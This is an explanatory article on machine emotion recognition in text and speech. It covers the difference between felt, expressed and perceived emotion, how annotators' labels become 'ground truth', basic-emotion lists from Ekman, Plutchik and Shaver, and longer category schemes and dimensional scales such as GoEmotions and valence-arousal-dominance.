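# Emotion recognition in text and speech by machine: categories, intensity scales and whether expression reveals feeling

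## What does an emotion recognition system claim to recognise?

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotion label to something a person has written or said. A company might use it to find angry customer emails, or to warn staff during a phone call that the caller sounds upset. Researchers who work with text usually call the task emotion analysis or emotion classification, while those who work with recordings call it speech emotion recognition. Related systems do the same with pictures of faces.

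### Inputs and outputs

The input is text, a voice recording, or both. Software that handles phone calls can transcribe the speech and analyse the words, or it can analyse the sound itself. The sound carries prosody, which is how something is said: pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. Hume AI, a company that sells voice analysis, gives an example in *The Science of What a Voice Reveals*: a long pause before "yes" changes the meaning of the answer. A transcript normally omits the pause. According to Hume AI's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI*, English-speaking listeners in the United States and India could distinguish at least 12 emotional meanings in speech when the words stayed the same. Dina (2026), in *Modulate raises $25M to sell AI that listens to voice calls*, reported in September that Modulate, a Boston firm that also sells voice analysis, had raised the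 money to expand a platform that analyses voice signals without a transcript.

Outputs vary more than inputs do. The simplest output is one category from a fixed list, such as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Some systems return several categories at once, since a message can convey both relief and irritation, and some add an intensity, a number for how strongly the emotion is present. The lists can be very long. The software described in Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* has 415 expression names, and for each stretch of speech it returns scores between 0 and 1 for those that pass a cutoff. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) In a made-up example from Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use*, a caller complaining of twenty minutes on hold is scored 0.68 for frustration, 0.34 for tiredness and 0.12 for interest.

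Hume AI's documentation describes every score as a probability, though such a number is easy to misread as an amount of frustration. The company's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for an earlier version that it closed in June 2026, defined the score as the probability that an average human perceiver would use that emotion to describe the expression. On that reading, 0.68 is the estimated probability that an average listener would describe the expression as frustration.

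Other systems return a position on two scales instead of an emotion name. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Arousal, which some papers call activation, is how activated or calm it is. Rage is unpleasant and highly activated, gloom is unpleasant and low in activation, and contentment is pleasant and calm. Two numbers can describe a state that no single word fits. They can also put quite different states close together, such as fear and rage, which are both unpleasant and activated.

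### One message, several emotions

None of these formats settles whose emotion the output describes, or at what point between the writer's mind and the reader's. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, separate four things that research on emotion in text can study:

- **Felt emotion** is what the writer or speaker experiences. It is private, and researchers usually measure it by asking.
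- **Expressed emotion** is what the words or the voice convey, whether or not the person feels it.
- **Perceived emotion** is what a reader or listener takes the writer or speaker to be feeling or expressing.
- **The reader's own reaction** is what the reader feels on reading. A furious letter may frighten the person who opens it.

Studies often cover two of these at once, Bagdon and colleagues note, and rarely more.

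In an invented example, Maya's partner tells her that he will spend their free weekend with friends. She is hurt but does not want to show it, so she writes back, "Fine. Do whatever you want." A researcher then collects labels for the message from Maya, from three strangers who see only the text, and from a model trained on strangers' labels for thousands of other messages.

| Who gives the label | What they are asked | Answer | What the label measures |
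|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | What did you feel when you wrote this? | Sadness | Felt emotion, by self-report |
| Maya | What emotion does the message express? | None | Expressed emotion, as the writer sees it |
| Three strangers | What emotion is the writer expressing? | Anger, anger, none | Perceived emotion, by third-party labels |
| The model | The same question | Anger, 0.7 | A prediction of the strangers' labels |
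| One of the strangers | What did you feel when you read this? | Unease | The reader's own reaction |

Sadness, anger and unease can all be correct here, because each answers a different question. Expressed emotion is harder to determine, because Maya thinks her message conveys nothing much, two strangers think it conveys anger, and there is no obvious way to decide who is right. In practice researchers decide by choosing whom to ask, so a dataset of "expressed emotion" may hold writers' opinions of their own texts or strangers' opinions of them.

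The model's row depends on its training. If its developers had trained it on writers' reports of what they felt, the same output, "anger, 0.7", would be a wrong prediction about Maya's feelings. A user can't tell from the output which kind of prediction it is, and has to find out who labelled the training data and what question they answered.

Bagdon and colleagues compared felt and expressed emotion in real social media posts. They asked 1,101 people for posts, each combining text and an image, that they had written about an event that moved them. The participants named the emotions they had felt at the event and, separately, those they had expressed in the post. The main emotion differed in about a tenth of posts, ranging from 2% of those that expressed joy to 15% of those that expressed disgust. Participants tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added feelings they had not had.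 The one-in-ten figure probably does not apply to messages like Maya's, because people had chosen to publish these posts and were willing to share them with researchers. Some of the difference may also reflect the time between the event and the writing.

If Maya said her sentence brightly, a listener would take it as real permission, but if she said it in a flat, clipped voice, the listener would hear a quarrel starting. To collect many examples of such differences, researchers often hire actors and tell them which emotion to portray. These recordings are called acted speech, and the emotion the actor was told to portray, called the intended emotion, is one more target for a recognition system. Spontaneous speech is recorded without such instructions, for instance in an ordinary phone call.

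Acted speech is convenient because researchers can label each recording with the emotion the actor was told to portray. But an actor told to portray rage may not feel any, so the label is not evidence of felt emotion, and a listener may hear something other than rage. Commercial systems also use acted speech. Hume AI describes the emotion-labelled part of its speech training data as more than 270 hours of "mostly performed speech" in a post reproduced in *Hume Release Notes* (2026), Releasebot's third-party collection of the company's announcements.

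### Annotation and "ground truth"

Annotation means labelling examples so that a model can learn from them and its developers can score it. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A research team recruits several annotators, often through a crowdsourcing website where people do small tasks for pay, and sometimes from its own staff. Each annotator reads a text and picks from the list of emotions. The team then commonly keeps the majority answer. Maya's message would enter the dataset as "anger", with no record that the stranger saw no emotion in it.

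Developers call the resulting label the "gold standard" or the "ground truth". The term "ground truth" comes from mapping, where someone visits the place shown in an aerial photograph to check what is there. In machine learning, developers need a fixed set of answers to treat as correct so that they can count a model's errors. They can use a label this way even if nobody has checked it with the writer.

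Whether strangers' labels are suitable depends on the task. Li and colleagues accept them where the answer is a matter of fact, as when annotators mark which words in a sentence are people's names, and where the perceptions of others are the point, as in deciding whether a comment is toxic. They object to using such labels for what they call private states, such as emotions and opinions, where the text may hold only faint or ambiguous clues and only its author knows more.

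Researchers can also ask authors to label their own texts. Bagdon and colleagues consider these labels more accurate than strangers' labels, but slower and more expensive to collect. Researchers must first find the authors, who can label only what they wrote, whereas a stranger can label any text. Li and colleagues recruited 123 authors and collected 729 posts. Some researchers instead take the label from the text itself, for example by treating a hashtag such as "#angry" as the author's own statement.

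Asking the author does not guarantee a measure of feeling either. Li and colleagues write of private states throughout, but their survey told authors to select the emotions they believed the post *expressed*, so Maya would have answered "none". Bagdon and colleagues asked authors about both felt and expressed emotion, then had readers answer the same questions on the author's behalf, including how intensely the author had felt an emotion. Unlike most datasets, theirs allows felt, expressed and perceived emotion to be compared on the same post.

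### What the products offer

Call centres are an obvious market, because they already record their calls and score their staff on them. Voice agents, programs that talk with customers, are another. They might slow down, apologise or fetch a human when a caller sounds annoyed. Hume AI also lists job interviews, sales coaching and market research among the uses of its measurements. Li and colleagues mention therapeutic chatbots, content moderation and the detection of deception, where a misreading could hurt someone. Developers may not need a specialist supplier for any of this. Google's *Audio understanding*, a guide to its Gemini models, says the models can detect emotion in recorded speech.

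Hume AI's newest product, the Audio Decision API, shows how such companies word their claims. Announced on 2 November 2026, it takes a recording, a question in ordinary language and a set of permitted answers, all supplied by the user, and returns a probability for each answer. Hume AI's *Introducing the first audio-native decision model* advertises "the intelligence of millions of human listeners, built into one model", and its sample questions include "What emotion is the customer exhibiting?"

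Taken literally, this is a claim about perceived emotion, and the November announcements, as Releasebot reproduces them, mostly keep to it. They call whether a voice sounds frustrated "a question of perception", on which listeners do not always agree, and say that the model predicts the share of human raters who would choose each answer. The main evidence also concerns perceived emotion. In an initial evaluation, the model agreed with the average judgment of a panel of listeners 70.7% of the time, compared with 56.5% for an individual rater. The comparison used no reports from the speakers themselves. If the result holds across the questions customers will ask, the software predicts a panel's judgment better than a single listener does.

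The launch announcement's wording is inconsistent, though. It offers the sample question "Does the customer sound frustrated?" but elsewhere promises "identifying if the caller is frustrated". Changing "sound" to "is" turns a claim about the listener's impression into one about the caller's state of mind, and a call-centre manager reading a dashboard is unlikely to notice the change. Hume AI acknowledged the difference in the FAQ for its earlier product, warning that the measurements "are not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". In its article on the science of the voice, it goes further and states that "emotional meaning is defined by what human listeners perceive". Under that definition, a panel of listeners cannot be collectively mistaken about what a voice conveys, though they can still be mistaken about what the speaker feels.

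Whether an emotion recognition system matches observers is a separate question from whether it matches the person who wrote or spoke. Agreement with observers is measured by comparing the system's output with the labels of people who read the same text or heard the same recording. To measure agreement with the person, researchers need the writer or speaker to report what they felt. These reports are harder to collect and have errors of their own, since people forget and sometimes prefer not to say. The model that labelled Maya's message "anger" agrees with most observers but not with Maya. How well a system that matches observers will also match the person depends on how accurately observers judge what people feel.

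## Where do the short lists of basic emotions come from?

The strangers who labelled Maya's message could pick only from the emotions on the researcher's list. Most such lists, or category schemes, go back to American psychologists working on other problems. Paul Ekman studied photographs of faces, Robert Plutchik had a theory of how emotions evolved, and Phillip Shaver and his colleagues studied how people sort emotion words. Their lists overlap but differ enough to change the label a sentence receives.

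### Ekman's six

In the early 1960s, Ekman and his colleagues used photographs of actors posing what they believed to be the expressions of nine emotions. People chose the best word for each photograph from a small set of emotion words, and the team kept the photographs for which people reliably chose the expected word. This step eliminated contempt, interest and shame, leaving anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *Facial Expressions of Emotion*, the supplement to a critical review of research on faces, describes this selection and calls the focus on these six emotions "accidental, not based on theoretical considerations".

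Similar tests in other countries produced high agreement. *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language* (Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison, 1999) reports success rates of 62% to 95%, depending on the emotion and the culture. The best-known tests took place in Papua New Guinea, among people who could not read and had seen few Western faces. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, researchers asked the New Guineans to show how they would look if, for instance, their child had died. Americans recognised these poses with high accuracy, and the New Guineans reliably recognised American ones.

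In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) used "basic" to mean that emotions such as fear and anger are separate states, not just points on a scale from pleasant to unpleasant, and that they evolved to deal with "fundamental life-tasks" such as escaping danger. He proposed nine characteristics of a basic emotion and was frank about how much evidence he had for each.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Evidence in 1992, by Ekman's account |
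|---|---|---|
| Universal signal | People everywhere show and recognise its expression | Strong for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust; weaker for surprise and contempt |
| Presence in other primates | Apes or monkeys have a similar expression | Some for fear and anger, from old and casual studies |
| Distinctive physiology | The body changes in its own way, as when blood flows to the hands in anger | Found for anger, fear and disgust, perhaps sadness; not for enjoyment or surprise |
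| Universal causes | Similar events set it off everywhere, such as a loss for sadness | Mostly what people say in interviews and questionnaires |
| Coherence | Face and body change together | Contradictory |
| Quick onset | It can start in a fraction of a second | Some measurements |
| Brief duration | It usually lasts seconds | Preliminary |
| Automatic appraisal | The person judges the event quickly, often without awareness | Mostly an inference from the speed of the response |
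| Unbidden occurrence | The person does not choose it | Follows from the speed and the automatic appraisal |

Of Ekman's nine characteristics of basic emotions, only the signal, the physiology and the causes distinguish one emotion from another. The other six distinguish emotions from moods and other lasting states. Ekman left out how an emotion feels because he thought too little was known about how feelings relate to the other changes. He had no evidence from outside the West that each emotion has its own sound in the voice, though he expected researchers to find it.

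Li and colleagues, like many researchers in computing, cite Ekman's 1992 work for the six basic emotions. Ekman is much less definite in that paper. He calls it "more of a research agenda than a theory", and at one point he says only five emotions, not including surprise, share the nine characteristics. Elsewhere he lists thirteen basic or possibly basic emotions, including awe, guilt and embarrassment, and adds that the exact number doesn't matter to his approach.

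Ekman also treats each basic emotion as a family. Anger includes annoyance, fury, resentment and outrage, and he and a colleague had described more than 60 angry expressions. Enjoyment includes amusement, relief, pride in an achievement and contentment, partly because they all share one kind of smile. That smile is a reason to group them when looking at faces, but a poor reason to give "Thank God the scan was clear" and "I won!" the same label, since readers can easily distinguish relief from triumph by the words.

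### Plutchik's eight

In a theory published from 1962 onwards, Plutchik arranged eight emotions in four pairs of opposites. Fear and anger are opposites, for example, because fear prepares an animal to flee and anger prepares it to attack. Each emotion in his theory has three strengths.

| Emotion, from weak to strong | Opposite, from weak to strong |
|---|---|
| Serenity, **joy**, ecstasy | Pensiveness, **sadness**, grief |
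| Acceptance, **trust**, admiration | Boredom, **disgust**, loathing |
| Apprehension, **fear**, terror | Annoyance, **anger**, rage |
| Distraction, **surprise**, amazement | Interest, **anticipation**, vigilance |

Other emotions are blends of the basic ones, as orange is a blend of red and yellow. Joy and trust make love, anticipation and joy make optimism, and disgust and anger make contempt. "Basic" here has another meaning: a basic emotion is an ingredient of other emotions. Ekman mentions this meaning but does not adopt it.

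Plutchik's scheme suits computing because it provides names, a rough order of strength and a way to combine labels. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, a widely used list of English words and the emotions people associate with them, uses his eight basic emotions. But some of the scheme's classifications seem forced. Few people would describe boredom as mild disgust, and trust looks more like an attitude to someone than a passing emotion.

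### The list from sorted words

In a 1987 study, Shaver and his colleagues asked 100 students to sort 135 emotion words, written on cards, into piles of similar words. They then used a statistical method called cluster analysis to join the words that most often shared a pile into small groups, and the small groups into larger ones.

The result was a tree. As Hupka and colleagues describe it, the top level has only positive and negative emotions, and a lower one has 25 groups of near-synonyms. The level between them, which people find most useful in everyday talk, has love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. Love is new to the list, and disgust is missing because the students put it with words such as irritation and hate, and it ended up under anger. Shaver and his colleagues were unsure whether surprise belonged.

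Ekman had reservations about this method because the students were not feeling any emotion as they sorted the cards, and he saw no reason why vocabulary should match what people do when they are angry or afraid. This is a serious limitation for a theory of emotion. It matters less for labelling text, because labellers also have to decide which emotion word fits other words.

Hupka and colleagues looked for the 25 groups in dictionaries of other languages. They assumed that people had named the most widespread groups first. By this measure, anger and guilt came first, followed by adoration, alarm, amusement and depression. Five of these six loosely match Shaver's anger, love, fear, joy and sadness, which gives that list some support beyond English. The sixth, guilt, is not on any of the three lists.

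### One sentence, three labels

Suppose an annotator has to choose one label for each of two messages: "Can't wait to hug Grandma on Saturday!" and "The way he talks to waiters turns my stomach."

| List | Members | Likely label, Grandma | Likely label, waiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekman | Anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise | Happiness | Disgust |
| Plutchik | Anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise, trust | Anticipation | Disgust |
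| Shaver | Anger, fear, joy, love, sadness, surprise | Love | Anger |

The annotator has understood the first message the same way each time, yet the three datasets would record three different emotions. A model trained on Plutchik's labels would be marked wrong for "anticipation" when tested on Ekman's. The problem with the second message is harder to spot because "anger" is on every list. On Shaver's list it also covers disgust, so the same label can have different meanings in two datasets.

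Researchers who combine lists have to make such choices themselves. Li and colleagues wanted to sort 28 detailed labels into a few broad groups and noted that psychologists have not agreed on a set of basic emotions. They say their seven groups (joy, love, anger, surprise, fear, sadness and neutral) are based on the union of Ekman's and Shaver's lists, but that union would also include disgust.

### Why computing adopted them

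A short list of emotions has practical advantages, whether or not those emotions are basic in any psychological sense. It requires less labelling, because 12,000 sentences provide an average of 2,000 examples for each of six emotions but fewer than 450 for each of 28. The names are familiar, so annotators need little training. Later researchers also have a reason to keep an existing dataset's labels, because they can then compare their scores with earlier ones.

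Developers also had reason to think the science was settled. *Facial Expressions of Emotion* reports that 23 students and postdoctoral researchers were asked to search Google for "emotional facial expressions". Images appeared on 21 of the results pages, and the most prominent image on each of those pages showed the six faces. According to the supplement, computer scientists often draw on this popular view because they assume it has the best evidence.

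### "What's basic about basic emotions?"

Psychologists were arguing about the lists well before most of these datasets existed. In 1990 Andrew Ortony and Terence Turner compared fourteen theorists' lists of basic emotions and found that no emotion appeared on all of them. One list contained only pain and pleasure, while another had eleven entries, including courage and hope.

Ortony and Turner thought the theorists disagreed about what "basic" meant as well as which emotions were basic. Some called an emotion basic because evolution had built it in, and others because it contained no simpler emotions. An emotion could be basic in one sense and not in the other. *Don't give up on basic emotions* recounts that the two concluded that "there is no coherent nontrivial notion of basic emotion". They suggested that the basic units might be smaller than emotions. A lowered brow, for instance, might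 have its own meaning and appear in several emotions, including anger.

Ekman replied that the lists overlap far more than Ortony and Turner allowed. He thought much of the disagreement arose because theorists gave different names to members of the same emotion family, or counted moods and attitudes as emotions. He specified the two senses in which he used "basic". He also rejected their idea of smaller units, saying there was no evidence that the single muscle movements they described had a universal meaning. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp objected in *A critical role for "affective neuroscience" in resolving what is basic* (1992) that Ortony and Turner had ignored evidence for inherited emotional systems in the brain.

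Ekman's answer is a fairly good defence of his research. Anger, fear and sadness do recur under various names, and a theorist can study separate emotions without knowing how many there are. But people building a dataset have to fix the number before anyone labels a sentence, and they can't take it from Ekman's paper because he left it open.

Researchers still dispute whether surprise is an emotion. Ortony has since argued that it is not, because it need not be pleasant or unpleasant. Neta and Kim (2022) disagree in *Surprise as an Emotion*, and think it "very well could be" a basic emotion. The label also has a practical problem for a company sorting customer messages, because "surprise" fits "I can't believe you did this!" whether the customer is delighted or furious.

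### How many researchers accept the list?

In June 2014 Ekman emailed a short survey to 248 scientists who studied emotion with quantitative methods, and about 149 of them (60%) replied. He published the results in 2016 in *What Scientists Who Study Emotion Agree About*. He had a stake in the outcome, so he asked James Russell, a prominent critic of his work, to check the selection of participants and the questions. Russell found no bias in the selection apart from the exclusion of researchers who use qualitative methods.

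Of those who replied, 88% saw compelling evidence for universals in some aspect of emotion, and 80% saw it for universal signals in the face or voice. Ekman asked about individual emotions only if people had said that separate emotions were "most basic", either alone or together with dimensions such as pleasant and unpleasant. He gives their share as 74% of the sample, or about 110 people, although his figures for the two answers add up to 71%. The last column below gives the results recalculated as shares of everyone who replied.

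| Emotion | Accepted by those asked | As a share of all who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 91% | 67% |
| Fear | 90% | 67% |
| Disgust | 86% | 64% |
| Sadness | 80% | 59% |
| Happiness | 76% | 56% |
| Surprise | 40–50% | 30–37% |

The last column gives minimums, since some of the people who never saw the question might have accepted anger too. Even so, it would be wrong to quote the result as "91% of emotion scientists". The survey supports five emotions, not six. Of those asked, 32% accepted love, which is on Shaver's list, and 34% accepted contempt. The article gives no figure for Plutchik's trust or anticipation. Despite the low figure for contempt, the Paul Ekman Group, Ekman's company, now teaches that it is the seventh universal emotion.

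### Does a short list create agreement?

In a 1994 review, Russell criticised the photograph studies mainly for using forced choice, in which people must pick one word from a short list. He argued that this makes agreement look higher than it is. Someone who thinks a face looks frustrated, but finds no such word on the list, will probably choose "anger", and the researcher then counts that person as having recognised anger. People can also work by elimination, matching an unfamiliar face to whichever word they have not yet used.

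Russell had tested this a year earlier by showing people a standard "angry" face but leaving anger off the list. Most of them agreed that the face showed contempt, disgust or frustration, depending on the words he offered. According to *Facial Expressions of Emotion*, studies in the early twentieth century generally found that people varied widely in the emotions they saw in a face, except when the researchers gave them options to choose from. Ekman had used the argument himself against another psychologist's report that people across cultures recognised an expression of interest. He objected that they might have chosen the word "by exclusion".

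Ekman answered Russell the same year, pointing to new data from people who had described the faces in their own words. He had also argued in 1992 that the case for universal expressions did not rest on labels alone, since researchers had recorded the faces people make spontaneously. Mark Frank and Janat Stennett ran a more direct test in 2001 by adding the option "none of these terms are correct". People still chose the expected word more often than they would by chance, and they used the new option when they saw a made-up expression. Adding four more emotion words did not change the pattern.

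So forced choice did not create all of the agreement, but it can still inflate it. Agreement can also be better than chance and still be low, because guessing among six words is right only 17% of the time.

The same thing can happen with text. An annotator who thinks Maya sounds hurt will not find "hurt" on any of the three lists, and may choose sadness or anger instead. If others do the same, the dataset will show agreement on a word none of them would have used. A "none" option helps, but annotators may choose it either because the message conveys no emotion or because the right word is missing. Li and colleagues gave their annotators two such options, "neutral" for a post without emotion and "unrecognizable" for one they could not confidently label.

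## Do longer lists or continuous dimensions describe emotion better?

A longer list would help an annotator who thinks Maya sounds hurt. Researchers have also tried replacing the list with a few continuous scales, or with a record of how the person judged the event that caused the emotion. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023), a review by the computational linguist Roman Klinger, includes a sentence that is useful for comparing these approaches: "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt." Most readers thought the writer was sad, but the writer had felt proud. On Ekman's list, those readers would choose sadness and the writer would have to choose happiness, because Ekman counted pride in an achievement as a kind of enjoyment.

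### Twenty-seven emotions for Reddit

In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) present a widely used dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments. They wanted a list of emotions that covered those in the comments but had few near-synonyms, which make labelling harder. They started with emotions from an earlier study of people's reactions to videos and made sure to include Ekman's six. The initial list had 56 categories, according to *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025).

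Annotators then labelled 3,000 comments and could type in any emotion they found missing. The team revised the list and repeated the exercise with 2,000 new comments. They dropped boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness, which annotators rarely chose or could not agree on, and added desire, disappointment, pride, realization, relief and remorse. The final list still doesn't include "hurt". It has 12 positive emotions, 11 negative ones and 4 ambiguous ones (confusion, curiosity, realization and surprise), plus "neutral".

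This procedure favours emotions that a stranger can spot in a short comment. A calm person's comment, for example, may show no sign of calm. Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that choosing categories for ease of interpretation partly explains the agreement they later found. The 27 categories therefore list what readers perceive in Reddit comments, and would be a poor guide to how many emotions Reddit users feel.

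For the final dataset, three raters read each comment without its context and chose one or more emotions that the writer expressed. If no two of them shared a label, two more raters labeled the comment. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

The team also trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to predict the labels. The table shows the raters' agreement (kappa) and the model's performance (F1) on nine of the emotions. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. F1 also has a maximum of 1, and is high only if the model finds most examples of an emotion with few false alarms.

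| Emotion | A typical word | Raters' agreement (kappa) | Model's score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | thanks | 0.749 | 0.86 |
| Amusement | lol | 0.474 | 0.80 |
| Love | love | 0.555 | 0.78 |
| Fear | scared | 0.394 | 0.60 |
| Sadness | sad | 0.336 | 0.49 |
| Pride | proud | 0.148 | 0.36 |
| Annoyance | annoying | 0.192 | 0.34 |
| Relief | glad | 0.185 | 0.15 |
| Grief | died | 0.095 | 0.00 |

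Gratitude is easy to recognise because people who feel it usually write "thanks". Grief has few such words and is also very rare in the data. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), which still uses GoEmotions, counts 36,308 training comments with exactly one label. Of these, only 39 are labelled grief, 51 pride, 85 nervousness and 88 relief. Demszky and colleagues had tried to balance the emotions before labelling began, but admiration still appeared 30 times as often as grief. Their model tended to mistake grief for sadness and pride for admiration.

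The model's average F1 was 0.46 on the full list. It rose to 0.64 when the team merged the 27 emotions into Ekman's six, and to 0.69 when they used only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. Much of this gain comes from making the task easier, since calling grief "sadness" no longer counts as a mistake. The merging is also crude, because it counts all 12 positive emotions as joy, and curiosity as surprise. Still, anyone can merge detailed labels later, whereas splitting "joy" into relief and pride would mean labelling the comments again. I expect this to matter to a company that doesn't yet know which distinctions it needs.

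The writer of the funeral sentence could choose "pride" from this list, but readers who picture a sad occasion would still choose sadness or grief. A model trained on those readers' labels would probably do the same, with only 51 examples of pride to learn from. A longer list gives readers more words for what they perceive, but it doesn't give them more information about the writer.

### Counting emotions

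For *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner collected 853 people's reports about 2,185 short videos to try to work out how many emotions there are. Cowen also worked on GoEmotions and later founded Hume AI. Some participants watched 30 videos each and marked which of 34 emotion words described what they felt. Others watched 12 each and rated their feelings on 14 scales, including valence and arousal. Unlike the Reddit labels, these are people's reports of their own feelings.

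Their method counts a distinction between emotions only if different people reproduce it. If one group feels anxious at some videos and afraid at others, and a second group divides the same videos in the same way, anxiety and fear count separately. If people use the two words interchangeably, they count as one. Demszky and colleagues used a later version, called principal preserved component analysis, on the Reddit labels:

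1. Set one rater aside. Randomly split the other raters' judgments of each comment into two halves and average each half. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each comment and a column for each emotion.
2. Find the combinations of emotions that vary together most strongly across the two tables. Mathematically, these are the eigenvectors of XᵀY + YᵀX. One combination might be high on fear and low on anger.
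3. Score every comment on each combination, once from the judgments of the rater set aside and once from everyone else's. Correlate the two sets of scores, after removing whatever the earlier combinations explain.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and count the combinations whose correlations are reliably above zero.

Cowen and Keltner's title gives 27 categories for the videos, although Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, put the result at 24 to 26. The categories had no sharp boundaries, and reports shaded from anxiety into fear, then horror, then disgust, with videos at every point along the way. The number is therefore a count of the ways people's reports can differ rather than of separate groups.

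It also depends on the medium. In other studies, Cowen and his colleagues found 28 kinds of emotion in facial expressions, 24 in sounds such as laughs and sighs, 13 in music and 12 in speech prosody. The speech study, from 2019, is probably the basis for Hume AI's figure of at least 12 emotional meanings. As Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024), in *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, describe it, the team analysed 2,519 speech samples from 100 actors in five cultures. Of the 30 categories on offer to listeners, only 12 proved distinct, and these too were joined by gradients. ("Dimension", the usual word for these 12, means a distinguishable kind of emotion here, not a scale like valence.)

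*Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* reports a less favourable result. Listeners recognised awe and interest, both among Cowen's 12, better than chance from nonverbal sounds but not from prosody. The two results may be compatible, because Cowen's method requires listeners to agree with one another, while a recognition test requires them to name the intended emotion. Listeners can agree that they hear awe in a recording where the actor was trying to express something else.

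The method can't find more emotions than the rating form lists. All 27 GoEmotions categories passed, so we don't know from this analysis whether a list of 50 would have produced 50. The method tests whether categories are distinct on average over thousands of comments, so even faint distinctions pass with enough data. Grief passed, although two raters looking at the same comment agreed on it only slightly more often than chance.

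Azari and colleagues reanalysed the video reports with other methods and got different results. A common way of choosing the number of components gave five. Grouping the videos by their ratings on the 14 scales gave three clusters, each a mixture of emotions. A technique for finding topics in collections of documents gave no clear number. Some of this is expected given Cowen and Keltner's gradients, since a method that looks for separate clusters will struggle where emotions blend. But the results make 27 look like the product of one reasonable method, so dataset builders shouldn't treat it as the true number of emotions.

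### Forty categories for the voice

The longest of these lists, with 40 categories, is used in *VOICENET* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026), a set of test recordings for software that analyses voices. Some of the team had developed the categories for earlier work on faces. They scanned the 946-page *Handbook of Emotions*, had GPT-4 pick out nouns for emotions, removed duplicates to leave about 170, and sorted these into 40 groups with advice from psychologists. The list includes concentration, pain, fatigue, intoxication and sourness, which the developers admit is mainly a taste. No step in this procedure tested whether listeners can tell the 40 categories apart.

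Three psychology experts listened to clips of unscripted speech and judged one emotion at a time as absent, weakly present or strongly present. When weak and strong both count as "present", the experts were unanimous on 32.7% of items, compared with 25% if each had tossed a coin. The kappa was 0.086, about as low as for grief on Reddit. Unanimity was highest for gratitude (68%) and interest (60%), and lowest for intoxication (19%) and infatuation (21%).

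The length of the list may not explain the result, because the experts judged one emotion at a time and never had to search through 40 names. Faint cues in ordinary speech, or different ideas of what counts as "weakly present", could also explain it. To measure the effect of the list's length, someone would have to collect judgments of the same clips with a short list.

Software didn't always do well on the emotions experts agreed about, either. The best model the team tested ranked clips fairly well for distress, anger and sadness but very poorly for interest, even though the experts had agreed on interest unusually often.

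### Valence, arousal and dominance

In 1980 James Russell, the critic of forced choice, arranged emotion words in a circle. Valence runs from left to right and arousal from bottom to top, so excitement is at the upper right, contentment at the lower right and gloom at the lower left. Neighbouring emotions blend into one another, which is consistent with the gradients that Cowen and Keltner found.

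Scales make better use of data than long lists do. A model can learn something about valence and arousal from every rated comment, while GoEmotions has only 39 single-label comments from which it could learn about grief. Scales also distinguish small mistakes from large ones. Confusing annoyance with anger changes a comment's valence and arousal ratings only slightly, but counts as a complete error when each emotion has its own category. Annotators using scales don't have to find the right word, although they do have to agree on what "6 out of 9 for arousal" means.

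Dimensional ratings have a practical drawback because they place fear and anger close together. A bank employee who sees "unpleasant, highly activated" can't tell whether the caller is frightened that someone has emptied her account or furious about a fee. The difference affects how the employee should respond, since a frightened caller needs reassurance and an angry one may need a refund.

Russell and Albert Mehrabian had already proposed a third scale in 1974, dominance, which measures how far a person feels in control of a situation. It is usually high in anger and low in fear, so it separates the two callers. More scales separate more emotions, but some information is still lost. Azari and colleagues gave a neural network each video's average ratings on all 14 scales and had it choose among nine emotion categories. It was right 47% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of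 its errors must reflect noisy labels, since the team labeled each video with the emotion that most viewers had reported.

The three scales would record the misunderstanding of the funeral sentence clearly, since the writer would probably be on the pleasant side with high dominance, and the readers' guess would be unpleasant with low dominance. But if the writer felt proud and grieving at once, a single valence rating would fall near the middle, as if the funeral had stirred no strong feeling, whereas GoEmotions raters could tick both emotions.

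### Judging the event

Appraisal theories explain emotions by how a person evaluates, or appraises, an event, including whether they expected it, whether it helps or hinders their goals, who caused it, and whether they can cope with it. Someone who misses a train may feel angry if they blame the railway and guilty if they blame themselves. Bagdon and colleagues draw on the psychologist Klaus Scherer, who describes emotion as the outcome of a series of such checks. Researchers can ask annotators to rate these appraisals instead of naming the emotion, or to do both.

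An early attempt, *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020), added appraisals to 1,001 event descriptions that already had emotion labels. The annotators had no access to the writers' private states, so the team simplified its guidelines. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021) found that annotators agreed more when they saw the emotion label along with the text than when they saw only the text. But an annotator who is told that a writer felt guilty will assume the writer was responsible, and the appraisal then repeats information already in the emotion label.

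Enrica Troiano and her colleagues avoided this in 2023 by asking the people who had lived through the events. According to *Exploratory Study into Relations between Cognitive Distortions and Emotional Appraisals* (2025), their corpus has 6,600 event descriptions with ratings for 21 appraisals on five-point scales. The funeral sentence comes from this project. In Klinger's account, pride went with a judgment of being in control, and sadness with the opposite judgment. The appraisals show that the readers went wrong by imagining someone to whom a death had happened, when the writer was describing something they had organised.

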